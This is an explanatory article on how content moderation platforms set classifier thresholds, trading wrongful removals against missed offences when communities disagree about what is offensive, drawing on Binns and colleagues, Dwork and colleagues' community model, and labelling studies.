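# Choosing between wrongful removals and missed offence when communities disagree about what is offensive

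## The two errors and the choice between them

Content moderation is deciding which comments a website keeps up and which it takes down. Large platforms receive far more comments than their staff can read, so many rely partly on a moderation classifier, a program that scores how likely each comment is to break a rule or offend. Such programs remove some comments that should have stayed up and leave up some that should have come down. With a given program, a platform can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

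The choice gets harder when the people on a platform disagree about what is offensive, because they also disagree about which removals were mistakes. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) suggested that a platform that wants diverse participation should choose by asking what makes people with under-represented views leave, and reducing that.

### From comment to score to action

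A classifier learns from a large set of comments that developers pay people to label, for instance as toxic or not. In a simple design, like the one Binns and colleagues used, a program counts the words and two-word phrases in each comment, and a statistical model finds the weights for them that best reproduce the labels. To score a new comment, the program adds up the weights of the words and phrases in it and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Newer systems use neural networks instead of word counts, but they produce the same sort of score.

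To use the score, somebody has to set a threshold above which the platform acts. Talk, a comment system for news sites, had a default threshold of 0.8. According to *Toxic Comments*, a page of The Coral Project's documentation for Talk, a commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to reword it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk holds it for a human moderator. Other platforms delete the comment or show it to fewer people. In every case, raising the threshold makes moderation more permissive because fewer comments score above it.

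Talk took its scores from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Many studies of online abuse rely on it, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or examine it. The service's main score is for "toxicity", which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day.

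People disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.8 means. In a GitHub thread about a similar classifier, a user quoted Perspective's documentation as saying that 8 out of 10 people would perceive such a comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading. They note that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section, and they find that the scores match neither the severity of a comment nor the level of agreement among labellers. Researchers have often picked a threshold such as 0.7 without explaining why. The reply in the GitHub thread also suggested starting at 0.7, and added that the right value depends on how willing one is to tolerate each kind of error.

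### Counting the errors

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is an acceptable comment that the platform takes down. A missed offence, or false negative, is an offensive comment that it leaves up. Suppose for the moment that everyone agrees which comments are which. Three more quantities then describe how a classifier performs:

- Prevalence is the share of all comments that are offensive.
- Recall is the share of offensive comments that the classifier flags. A recall of 60% means that it finds 60 of every 100 offensive comments and misses 40.
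- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are offensive. At a precision of 80%, one flagged comment in five is a mistake.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that the prevalence of hate speech on Twitter averaged 0.29% across eight languages. At that rate, 1,000,000 comments would include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 acceptable ones. A hypothetical platform removes everything above its threshold and can choose between two settings, whose error rates are invented for this example.

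| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful comments flagged (recall) | 80% | 50% |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hateful comments removed | 2,320 | 1,450 |
| Missed offences | 580 | 1,450 |
| Wrongful removals | 9,971 | 997 |
| Precision | about 19% | about 59% |

At the lower threshold the classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable comment in a hundred, which sounds accurate, and yet about four out of five removals are wrongful. The cause is the low prevalence. One percent of 997,100 is a much bigger number than 80% of 2,900. Writing *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of acceptable comments flagged, the general formula is

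precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *r* and *f* unchanged, precision rises steeply with *p*. On a test set that was half hateful, the same classifier at the same lower threshold would have a precision of nearly 99%. So a classifier's precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to its precision on a live platform.

Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one keeps 8,974 acceptable comments from being removed and leaves 870 more hateful ones up, so it avoids roughly ten wrongful removals for each additional missed offence. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed offence is compared with a wrongful removal, which these counts don't measure. Someone who thinks one missed hateful comment does more damage than about ten wrongful removals should keep the lower threshold; otherwise, they should raise it.

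The accuracy assumed for the invented classifier is also generous. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages they tested. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. If the same were true of the million comments here, a platform would have to flag about 32,000 to find 1,450 hateful ones, a precision below 5%.

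A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. One that flagged 85% of the hateful comments and 0.05% of the acceptable ones would leave the platform with 435 missed offences and about 499 wrongful removals, fewer of each than at either setting in the table.

Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, shows how much the choice of classifier can matter. Ofcom ran two classifiers on a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech. Perspective had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.13. HateXplain, a model that academics had trained on very similar posts, had almost the same precision, 0.78, but a recall of 0.78. Perspective therefore missed 87 of every 100 hateful posts, while HateXplain missed 22.

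HateXplain missed fewer hateful posts than Perspective but flagged more acceptable ones. It flagged about six times as many posts at equal precision, so it wrongly flagged around 22 acceptable posts for every 100 hateful posts, against three or four for Perspective. The test also favoured HateXplain, and Ofcom cautioned that Perspective might do far better than HateXplain on other data.

### When communities disagree about the labels

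All of these counts need a list of which comments are truly offensive. This list, which researchers call the ground truth, records the judgments of the particular people who were asked. Even trained native speakers working from a written policy reached only moderate agreement when they labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Some disagreement about what is offensive comes from carelessness or ambiguity, and some comes from differing norms of offence, the standards that communities share for which comments are unacceptable. Binns and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the single ground truth with one set of labels for each norm and counting a classifier's errors separately against each set.

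When each community counts errors by its own standard, better engineering can't eliminate them all. Suppose communities A and B disagree about whether 1,000 comments are offensive. Removing one of these comments is a wrongful removal to the community that finds it acceptable, and leaving it up is a missed offence to the other. Each disputed comment therefore produces exactly one error whatever the platform does, so the two communities together will count at least 1,000. A classifier that reproduced A's labels perfectly would still make 1,000 errors by B's.

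Precision also changes with the labels. At the higher threshold in the table, the platform removed 1,450 comments that were hateful by the labels in use. If B regards 500 of those as acceptable and agrees with all the other labels, precision is about 39% by B's labels, compared with 59% by A's.

Consider the comment "Most cisgender people never have to think about this." The word describes people whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth, and The Advocate notes that the American Psychological Association includes it in its glossary. Elon Musk, who owns X (formerly Twitter), takes another view. In June 2023 he declared that "cis" and "cisgender" were slurs on the platform, as Fortune (2023) reported. By May 2024, according to Salon (2024), X's app was telling users that posts with the term would have limited reach. For readers who use the word as a plain description, that restriction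 is a wrongful one. By Musk's norm, leaving the comment alone would be a missed offence. More training data would not help here, because the two sides agree about what the comment means and disagree about whether the word is acceptable. (Musk's declaration is evidence of an owner's norm, of course, and not of how many X users share it.)

Whether a post is offensive sometimes depends on who wrote it. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use among themselves without hostility. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities to judge posts containing such words twice, first imagining that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. For slurs against gay and Black people, they tended to want fewer posts reported as hate speech when they imagined that the author belonged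 to the group. A program that scores only the text must give a post the same score in both cases, so any threshold will treat the two authors alike.

The annotators also disagreed a good deal with one another. "A community's norm" is therefore a simplification that usually means something like the majority view among whichever members the researchers asked.

Binns and colleagues conclude that no classifier can be neutral, which they describe as a relatively uncontroversial claim. They add a reason that would hold even if everyone agreed on every label. A classifier trained on past judgements restricts future speech according to those judgements, while standards of acceptable speech keep changing, becoming stricter in some ways and looser in others.

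### The rule that Binns and colleagues proposed

If no classifier is neutral, a platform has to decide whose errors to reduce. In their discussion section, Binns and colleagues distinguish two aims the platform might have.

The first is a homogeneous safe space, a community that deliberately enforces its own norm of offence instead of seeking a mix of norms. They consider this a legitimate goal. Such a space may forbid speech that is fine elsewhere, or allow speech that would offend outsiders. Having one norm also simplifies the problem, because there is only one set of labels and the moderators again face the trade-off in the table.

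The second aim is a conversation among people with different norms. For this, Binns and colleagues suggest looking for the balance of error rates that "optimises diverse participation". That balance depends on what drives away members of the minority community, meaning the group whose norm is under-represented on the platform (often but not necessarily a demographic minority). If they leave mainly because of over-zealous censorship, the platform should reduce wrongful removals and become more permissive. If they leave mainly because they see comments they find offensive, it should reduce missed offences and become less permissive.

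On a news site where most commenters and most of the people who labelled the training data are straight, gay commenters might start to leave. Under the rule, the site should raise its threshold if they are leaving because it keeps deleting jokes they make with each other using reclaimed slurs. It should lower the threshold if they are leaving because insults about them stay up for days. The site has to find out why people left, which evidence could show, without deciding whose sense of offence is correct. That seems to be the rule's main attraction, given that Binns and colleagues also believe no formula can determine how much each viewpoint must count for a classifier to be fair.

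They proposed this rule but did not test it. Their experiments compared classifiers trained on men's labels with classifiers trained on women's labels. They had no data on people leaving a platform, and they did not change the threshold on a live platform.

Their statement of the rule also depends heavily on the word "primarily". The gay commenters on the imagined site might leave for both reasons, or some for one and some for the other. With a single threshold for everyone, the site could then reduce one complaint only by making the other worse, and the rule would help only if one reason clearly outweighed the other.

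The standard tool, Perspective, covers only one of the two effects relevant to the rule. Jigsaw built its definition of toxicity around readers leaving a discussion, so a Perspective score doesn't indicate whether deleting a comment would drive away the person who wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues object that even among readers, the same comment can repel some people and engage others, so its effect isn't a property of the text. To apply the rule, a platform would need to measure both effects, particularly among members of the minority community, since an average over all users would mostly reflect the majority.

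## Theory: setting a threshold when people can leave

If a platform knew how often wrongful removals and missed offences drive people away, it could use a standard result about acting under uncertainty to calculate a threshold from those two rates.

### The standard rule

Let *q* be the probability that a particular comment is offensive. If the platform removes the comment, it makes a wrongful removal with probability 1 − *q*. If it leaves the comment up, it misses an offence with probability *q*. Call the cost of a wrongful removal *W* and the cost of a missed offence *M*, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. On average, removing the comment then costs (1 − *q*)*W* and leaving it up costs *qM*. Removal is cheaper when *qM* is larger than (1 − *q*)*W*, which is the same as

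*q* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.8 if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed offence, and 0.2 if a missed offence is four times as bad as a wrongful removal.

Elkan (2001) gave a more general form of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stressed that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a platform with a threshold of 0.2 deletes a comment that is 70% likely to be fine.

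*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* applied the formula to online text as early as 2010. It set the penalty for missing an act of vandalism at 1 and tried penalties from 1 to 50 for wrongly flagging a good edit. When the penalty for a wrongful flag was above 30, the best threshold on the data was 1, which made the program useless for telling good edits from bad.

The formula works only if *q* is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the comments it scores at 0.7 are offensive. If the classifier is uncalibrated, the formula gives the wrong threshold, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains, and the platform has to correct the scores or find a threshold by trial and error. Poor calibration is common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models, most of them small, as moderators and found that all six were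 overconfident. Adjusting a single number per model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The adjustment changed no decisions, because each model picked the likelier answer, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the same adjustment could change many decisions, because it pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5.

Prevalence causes a bigger problem. Suppose that a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, like the one behind Perspective's scores, and gives a comment a score of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance that it is offensive. Elkan shows how to convert this probability for a population with a different prevalence, provided that offensive comments look the same in both populations and so do acceptable ones. At the 0.29% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues estimated, the probability falls from 80% to about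 1.2%. A comment would need a score above roughly 0.997 to be more likely hateful than not. A platform that chose a threshold of 0.8 by weighing wrongful removals against missed offence, then applied it to the raw scores, would therefore remove far more than it meant to.

### Counting the costs in exits

Binns and colleagues proposed a rule that weighs each error by the number of people from the minority community whom it drives away, whether they leave the platform or just stop posting there.

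Suppose that a member of the minority community whose comment the platform wrongly removes leaves with probability *r* (an exit rate here, not recall). Suppose also that a missed offensive comment reaches *n* members of that community, and that each of them leaves because of it with probability *e*. A wrongful removal then costs *r* expected exits and a missed offence costs *n* × *e*, so the threshold is

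*r* / (*r* + *n* × *e*)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Exit rate after a wrongful removal (*r*) | Minority readers reached (*n*) | Exit rate per reader (*e*) | Expected exits per missed offence | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A reader in this example is 50 times less likely to leave over one offensive comment than an author is to leave over one wrongful removal. The two errors are still equal in the first row because a comment has one author and 50 readers. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *r* to *n* × *e*, so a platform that underestimated both by the same factor would still set the right threshold.

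Since *n* differs from comment to comment, a single platform-wide threshold is a compromise. A reply at the bottom of an old thread might reach two people, while a comment pinned under a popular article might reach thousands. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that one can give each record its own threshold in such cases. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which models moderation by a program and human reviewers together, similarly lets a post's harm grow while it stays up.

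The formula also applies only to comments by members of the minority community. When the platform wrongly removes a majority member's comment, nobody from the minority leaves over it, so this method counts no loss. If the platform can't tell who wrote a comment but knows that 20% of commenters belong to the minority, the expected loss from a wrongful removal falls to 0.2 × *r*, and the threshold in the first row drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. A platform that cares only about minority exits should therefore moderate quite strictly, even when wrongful removals and missed offences looked equally harmful. Most platforms would want to count majority exits as well, perhaps at a lower weight.

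Correct removals may also have a cost, because an author can resent losing a comment that really was offensive. If these authors leave as often as those whose comments the platform wrongly removed, every removal costs *r* and the threshold becomes *r* / (*n* × *e*). This raises the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.25 in the third row, but from 0.5 to 1 in the first, where the platform should then remove nothing. Elkan's general version of the formula covers this case. It requires a missed offence to cost more than a correct removal; otherwise, leaving everything up has the lowest cost.

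### What the formula leaves out

Removals can also affect onlookers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that people who saw explanations of why someone else's post was removed became more active than similar users who saw none. Small effects on many onlookers could outweigh the effect on the author. With 50 onlookers, a change of 0.0002 in each one's chance of leaving adds up to 0.01, which equals *r* in the first row.

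People may also see many missed offences. If *e* = 0.0002 and each comment has the same independent effect, someone who sees ten a week for a year has about a 10% chance of leaving. But the hundredth insult may hurt more than the first because it confirms a pattern, or less because the reader has got used to it. In either case, *e* depends on how many offensive comments the platform has already missed, which in turn depends on the threshold that *e* was supposed to determine.

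The formula also assumes that authors write the same comments whatever the threshold is. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) models authors who adjust their posts to stay within the rules while still getting attention. In that model, the best policy is to set the threshold close to a lot of content, where a small change is enough to make a post acceptable.

Opposed labels are a deeper problem because the threshold handles uncertainty about whether a comment is offensive, and a dispute like the one over "cisgender" may involve no such uncertainty. Removing the comment leads some members of one community to leave the platform, and keeping it leads some members of the other to leave, so the platform has to decide how much weight to give to losses from each community.

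### A model in which exits cause more exits

When someone leaves, their comments go with them, which changes what everyone else reads. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023) model this feedback in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*. Their model generalises Thomas Schelling's 1971 work on neighbourhoods, which showed that mild preferences for neighbours of one's own group can produce stark segregation.

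In the model, everything that people might post lies somewhere along a line. The line could run from left to right in politics, or from gentle to blunt. Each person posts at one spot, their speech point, and accepts whatever falls within an interval that contains it. A person gains 1 from each acceptable contribution and loses *b* from each unacceptable one. They stay if the total is not negative, which works out as needing the acceptable share of other people's content to be at least

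θ = *b* / (1 + *b*)

Dwork and colleagues call θ the participation threshold. It describes a person and is unrelated to a classifier's threshold. Someone who dislikes an unacceptable post four times as much as they like an acceptable one has *b* = 4 and needs 80% of the content to be acceptable.

The platform moderates by choosing a window, a stretch of the line within which it allows speech, and banning everyone whose speech point lies outside it. The others take turns, in any order, to join, stay or leave. Dwork and colleagues judge a window by comparing the number of people it keeps with the size of the largest compatible community, the largest set of people who would all be willing to stay if they were the forum's only members.

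If nobody tolerates any disliked content (θ = 1 for everyone), some window always keeps a community of this maximum size. Everyone in a compatible community must then accept everyone else, so each member's interval must cover the range from the group's leftmost speech point to its rightmost. The platform can set its window to exactly that range. Members will like anything anyone inside the window could post, so they join when their turn comes and never have a reason to leave.

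The guarantee gets weaker when users are more tolerant. If everyone's θ is at least some value above one half, a window can keep at least a share 2θ − 1 of the largest compatible community. For example, suppose θ = 0.8 and the members are lined up by speech point. Each member's interval is unbroken and can miss at most 20% of the others, so it must include the middle 60% of the line-up. Everyone, including the members of that middle group, therefore accepts the group's speech, and a window drawn around the group keeps all of it, whatever anyone else does. The guaranteed share is 80% at θ = 0.9 and 20% at θ = 0.6. At 0.5 or below, there are populations in which no window is sure to keep more than a handful of people.

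Tolerance may still help a forum, because the bound is a share of the largest compatible community, which can grow as people become more tolerant. The bound also describes the worst population and the worst order of arrival. In the bad cases that Dwork and colleagues construct for θ above one half, the people at the two ends of the window join first. Everybody between them can tolerate one end but not the other, so they stay away.

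The order of arrival also explains why a few trolls can do so much damage. In the model, a troll accepts everyone's content and posts things that nobody else accepts. If a troll is the first to join an empty forum, the next visitor finds only unacceptable content and leaves, as does everyone after that, even if thousands of them would have got on well together. A window that excludes the troll prevents this. The effect is much smaller in an established forum. If one troll joins 100 compatible members, its posts make up 1% of what each of them reads and drive out only those who need more than 99% acceptable content.

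Established forums can collapse in other ways, though. In one example, each of nine people finds exactly half of the others acceptable and leaves if that share falls below half. If the first person leaves, the second finds only three of the remaining seven acceptable and leaves too, and the exits can continue down the line until one person remains. If the platform had already excluded the two people at the far end, nobody else would have left after the first person did. So a platform may sometimes want to exclude a few members to keep the rest, if it can work out which ones.

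People also leave more readily when they have somewhere to go. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which the platform's best window excludes a small group. A rival opens with that group as its first members, and nearly everyone else follows. In another population they describe, the existing platform can choose among many windows without losing anyone it hasn't banned. Users' preferences determine which of these cases a real platform resembles.

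### Why more personalisation can shrink a community

Personalising feeds lowers everyone's participation threshold. If the feed shows a user only a fraction λ of the content they dislike, *b* becomes λ*b* in the formula for θ. Any group that was compatible before stays compatible, so the largest compatible community can't get smaller. But Dwork and colleagues prove that the community a platform can keep may shrink, even if the platform picks the best window each time.

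These invented numbers fit their construction. A forum with 101 members allows everything. Six members speak at 1 and 55 at 2, and all 61 accept content from 1 to 2. The other 40 speak at 4 and accept content from 2 to 4. Outside the forum are 30 people who speak at 3 and accept content from 2 to 3. Everybody has *b* = 1.5, so each person needs at least 60% of the content to be acceptable to them.

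At first nobody joins or leaves. The members at 1 and 2 accept 60 of the 100 other members, which is just enough. The 30 outsiders would accept only the 55 people at 2, about 54% of the forum, so they stay away. Then the platform starts hiding a third of what each user dislikes, which lowers everyone's requirement to 50%, and the 30 outsiders join. The members at 1 and 2 now accept only 60 of 130 others, or 46%, so they leave. The newcomers had come for the people at 2, so they leave too, leaving 40 members.

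A new window can limit the loss but not prevent it. The newcomers speak at 3, so a window that includes both 2 and 4 can't keep them out. The best remaining choice is to allow speech from 1 to 3, which bans the 40 people at 4 and leaves a forum of 91.

Dwork and colleagues use a sports forum as a real-world illustration. At first, fans of a single team stay away because too little of the discussion is about their team. A more personalised feed brings them in, their posts take over, and the people who came for general discussion of the league leave. This proves that personalisation can backfire, but it doesn't show how often it does.

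### One window, two kinds of minority

The model also shows how one moderation policy can retain one minority community and expel another. In an invented forum of 100 people, 60 mild users speak at 1 on a scale of bluntness and 20 blunt users speak at 3. Both groups accept everything from 0 to 3. The other 20 people are a minority community, and the platform is considering a window from 0 to 2.

In case A, members of the minority speak mildly, at 1, but accept only 0 to 2 and need 85% of content to be acceptable. Without moderation, each of them accepts the 60 mild users and the 19 other members of the minority. That is 79 of 99 people, or about 80%, so they leave. With the window in place, the platform bans the 20 blunt users, and the minority stays because it finds everything acceptable.

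In case B, minority members themselves speak bluntly, at 3, and accept everything from 0 to 3. They are satisfied in the unmoderated forum, but applying the same window drives them out.

| | Without moderation | With a window from 0 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case A: minority speaks at 1, accepts 0 to 2 | 80 people stay; the minority leaves | 80 people stay, including the minority |
| Case B: minority speaks at 3, accepts 0 to 3 | All 100 people stay | 60 people stay; the platform bans the minority |

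Case B corresponds to the gay commenters who joke with reclaimed slurs, and case A to those who leave because insults stay up. In case A the platform ends up with 80 people under either policy, so its total membership doesn't show that one policy keeps the minority and the other loses all of it.

In case A, the platform also has milder options than banning every blunt user. The minority needs 85% of the people it sees to be acceptable. If its members saw the posts of only 13 of the 20 blunt users, 79 of the 92 people they saw would be acceptable, which is just above 85%, so they would stay and so would everyone else. A personalised feed could do this, and it would do no harm here because no outsiders are waiting to join.

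Suppose half of the minority is like case A and half like case B. Without moderation, the ten people who dislike bluntness leave, because they accept only 69 of the 99 others. With the window, the platform bans the ten who speak bluntly. It loses half of the minority either way, so the question of what *primarily* drives the minority away has no answer. Strict moderation also loses the 20 blunt users in the majority.

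### A uniform rule with unequal effects

Both the threshold formula and the window model explain exits by what the platform removes or leaves up. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) describes a case where people fall silent for a different reason. The platform has two political camps, one larger than the other. Some members of each camp write toxic posts and the rest write civil ones. Everyone agrees on which posts are toxic, and the platform removes the same share of toxic posts from both camps. It never removes a civil post, so it makes no wrongful removals.

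Strict moderation can still discourage civil authors in the smaller camp. Readers have limited attention, so when toxic posts disappear, each remaining post reaches more people. Whether an author welcomes the extra readers depends on how those readers react. Readers in the model dislike both toxicity and posts from the other camp, and the second dislike has a weight α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.5 and a platform split 80 to 20, the model predicts that 100 readers of a civil post by a minority author will produce an average of 30 approving reactions and 45 hostile ones. A civil post by a majority author would get 45 approving reactions and 30 hostile ones. If a hostile reaction discourages an author as much as an approving one encourages them, additional readers make the majority author post more and the minority author post less.

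The result depends heavily on that condition. Bao and Liu write ω for the weight of a hostile reaction relative to an approving one, and allow values from −1 up to just below 0. With ω = −0.2, the minority author's 45 hostile reactions count for only 9 against 30 approving ones, and stricter moderation now leads this author to post more. For an 80 to 20 split, their formula gives the following tipping points.

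| Weight of a hostile reaction (ω) | Civil minority authors post less when α is above |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 | 0.63 |
| −0.2 | 0.94 |
| −0.1 | never |

So the spiral occurs over a wide range of conditions if hostility weighs as much as approval, and hardly ever if it weighs a fifth as much. Bao and Liu's chart of the result uses ω = −1, the value most favourable to their argument. They cite research in which about 22% of online creators held back content to avoid negative reactions. That is evidence that hostility deters some people, but it doesn't show whether ω is closer to −1 or to −0.1.

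A second assumption, that the platform moderates posts but not reactions, matters even more for comment sections. Bao and Liu acknowledge that removing some hostile reactions would have much the same effect as moving ω towards zero. In a comment section, a hostile reply is also a comment, so a classifier that catches toxic comments should catch some of those replies. The mechanism therefore seems more plausible for a video site, where dislikes and replies are separate from the videos, than for a news site's comments.

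If the mechanism is real, it complicates the choice between the two errors. A civil minority author may stop posting even though the platform has never removed one of their comments and toxicity has gone down. Some of the hostile replies may be offensive by the minority's norm, and so count as missed offences. But others will be part of a large volume of ordinary disagreement, which no threshold is meant to remove.

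Bao and Liu also consider personalised feeds. Showing posts mainly to the author's own camp shields minority authors from hostility but gives them a smaller audience, so it encourages them only when dislike between the camps is strong. If moderation is lax, it also encourages the minority's toxic authors, who now post to a friendlier audience. People in this model can stop posting but can't leave the platform. Bao and Liu conjecture that allowing readers to leave would make the spiral worse, because minority readers would go first, but they don't derive this result.

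### The numbers that the models need

All three approaches take people's reactions as given. The threshold formula depends on *r* and *e*, the window model on everyone's interval and θ, and the spiral of silence on α and ω. The conclusions are sensitive to these inputs. A fourfold change in one of them moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, and in case A the minority would have stayed in the unmoderated forum if it had needed 75% acceptable content instead of 85%. Without measured exit rates, a platform can use the models to decide what to measure, but not whether to raise or lower its threshold.

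Dwork and colleagues prove that a platform can find a good window from a fairly small random sample of users when each user's θ is above one half and a large share of the population could form a compatible community. But the platform has to know the intervals and speech points of the people in the sample. A survey might ask about these, although what people say they would tolerate may differ from what makes them leave.

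The exit rate *e* would be especially hard to measure because it is so small. Suppose a platform wanted to tell whether *e* is 0.0002 or 0.0004, a difference that would move the threshold in the first row of the table from 0.5 to 0.33. At 5% significance and 80% power, an experiment that showed each reader one comment would need about 118,000 minority readers in each of two groups. Telling an *r* of 0.01 from one of 0.02 would take only about 2,300 authors per group. A platform is therefore likely to know much more about the harm from its removals than about the harm from each comment it missed, and it could easily mistake the better-measured harm for the bigger one. Experiments that change what people see for weeks are more likely to find an effect, but they measure the effect of a whole feed rather than of a single comment.

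Some researchers have started to use measured user responses in their models. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) fits a model of user behaviour to a large experiment and estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of such posts by only 0.16%. Its simulations also account for the risk that users leave. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues simulate a platform that regularly compares its state, such as the amount of harmful content and the level of user activity, with target values and adjusts its moderation accordingly. They take the effects of removals, bans and warnings from earlier studies. This approach would suit a platform whose exit rates change over time, because the platform could correct a bad threshold as evidence came in.

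The moderator in that simulation still needs targets, and weights for how much each matters. When communities disagree about what is offensive, those weights would have to include the value of keeping a member of each community. A platform could learn from measured exit rates that a lower threshold would keep ten members of one community and lose five of another, but it would still have to decide whether to make that exchange.

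## Labelling studies: how much communities disagree about offence

The rule that Binns and colleagues proposed assumes that a minority community has its own norm of offence. To test this, researchers ask people from different groups to label the same comments. They then measure how well the labels agree, or train a separate classifier on each group's labels and compare the results.

It makes sense to speak of a gay norm of offence, and to measure errors against it, if gay raters agree closely with one another and disagree with straight raters, but much less sense if they disagree with one another nearly as much as they do with everyone else.

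### How researchers measure agreement

Raters can agree on most comments for a dull reason. When few comments are offensive, even people who label at random agree most of the time. Many studies therefore report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as shuffled labels would show, and a negative value means less. Chance and colleagues cite 0.80 as the threshold for high agreement.

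Alphas from different sets of comments are hard to compare because alpha depends on the share of comments that raters call offensive. Suppose raters call 10% of comments offensive, and any two of them differ on 9% of comments. If the labels were shuffled, two raters would differ by chance on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so alpha is 0.5. If raters still differed on 9% of comments but called half of them offensive, chance disagreement would be 50% and alpha would be 0.82.

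Agreement measures can also hide a small group's disagreement. If a tenth of raters belong to a minority community, and all of them reject a comment that everybody else accepts, about 82% of rater pairs still agree about it. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) argue for measuring polarisation instead, meaning whether the ratings of a comment form separate peaks.

### Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels

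Binns and colleagues used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. An earlier project had paid crowdworkers to rate the comments on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", with ten workers rating each comment. About 56% of the workers said they were men and 29% said they were women.

Alpha was 0.494 among the men and 0.468 among the women. The difference is small but probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The women also rated the comments very slightly less toxic on average.

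For each comment, the researchers drew ten ratings at random from the women who had rated it, from the men, or from a mix of both, and averaged them. They made ten training sets of each kind, trained a classifier on each set, and tested the 30 classifiers on new comments with labels drawn in the same way. The table gives the average results.

| Labels used for training | Recall on women's labels | Recall on men's labels | Acceptable comments flagged, women's labels | Acceptable comments flagged, men's labels |
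| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women's | 42.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Men's | 42.0% | 46.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Mixed | 45.2% | 49.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Whichever labels they were trained on, the classifiers detected a smaller share of the comments that women considered toxic than of those that men considered toxic. Binns and colleagues say that this could make the classifiers unfair to women because they show "more false positives" on women's labels, meaning that they flag more speech that women find acceptable. Their numbers don't fit that description, because the larger difference was in missed offence. When women's labels defined toxicity, the classifiers missed 4.0 to 4.6 percentage points more of the toxic comments and flagged only 0.1 to 0.3 points more of the acceptable ones. The phrase "more false positives" appears in both the preprint and the authors' copy of the conference paper.

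The slip matters because the two errors call for opposite changes to the threshold. A site that relied on the text would raise its threshold to help women, but would then miss even more of what they find toxic.

(The small difference in wrongful flags could matter too if it is real. With the classifiers trained on men's labels, an extra 0.3% of acceptable comments outnumbers an extra 4.4% of toxic ones when prevalence is below about 6%. But Binns and colleagues report finding no such disparity, and I-don't-know-which-way noise of a few tenths of a point would be enough to erase it.)

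The training labels made little difference. Training on women's labels instead of men's raised recall on women's test labels by 0.7 points, whereas recall differed by about four points between the men's and women's test labels. Women agreed with one another less than men did, which would make their labels harder for any classifier to predict. The sampling may also have added to the gap. There were so few women among the raters that the ten "female" ratings of a comment must often have repeated two or three people's answers, and an average over fewer people is noisier.

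Classifiers trained on mixed labels had the highest recall on every test set. They also flagged more of the acceptable comments, so a lower threshold would have produced part of that gain without mixed labels.

Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because the dataset made it easy to draw balanced samples. They warned against general conclusions about gender and offence, so the experiment is best read as a demonstration of a method.

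### What a rater's identity predicts

A much larger study found no significant gender difference. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments. The researchers then estimated how much each of a rater's traits changed the odds that they would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

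The last column below converts those odds ratios into percentages, assuming for illustration a rater who would otherwise call 30% of comments toxic.

| Trait | Odds ratio | Share of comments called toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion very important (compared with not important) | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
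| Woman (compared with man) | 0.95, not significant | 29% |
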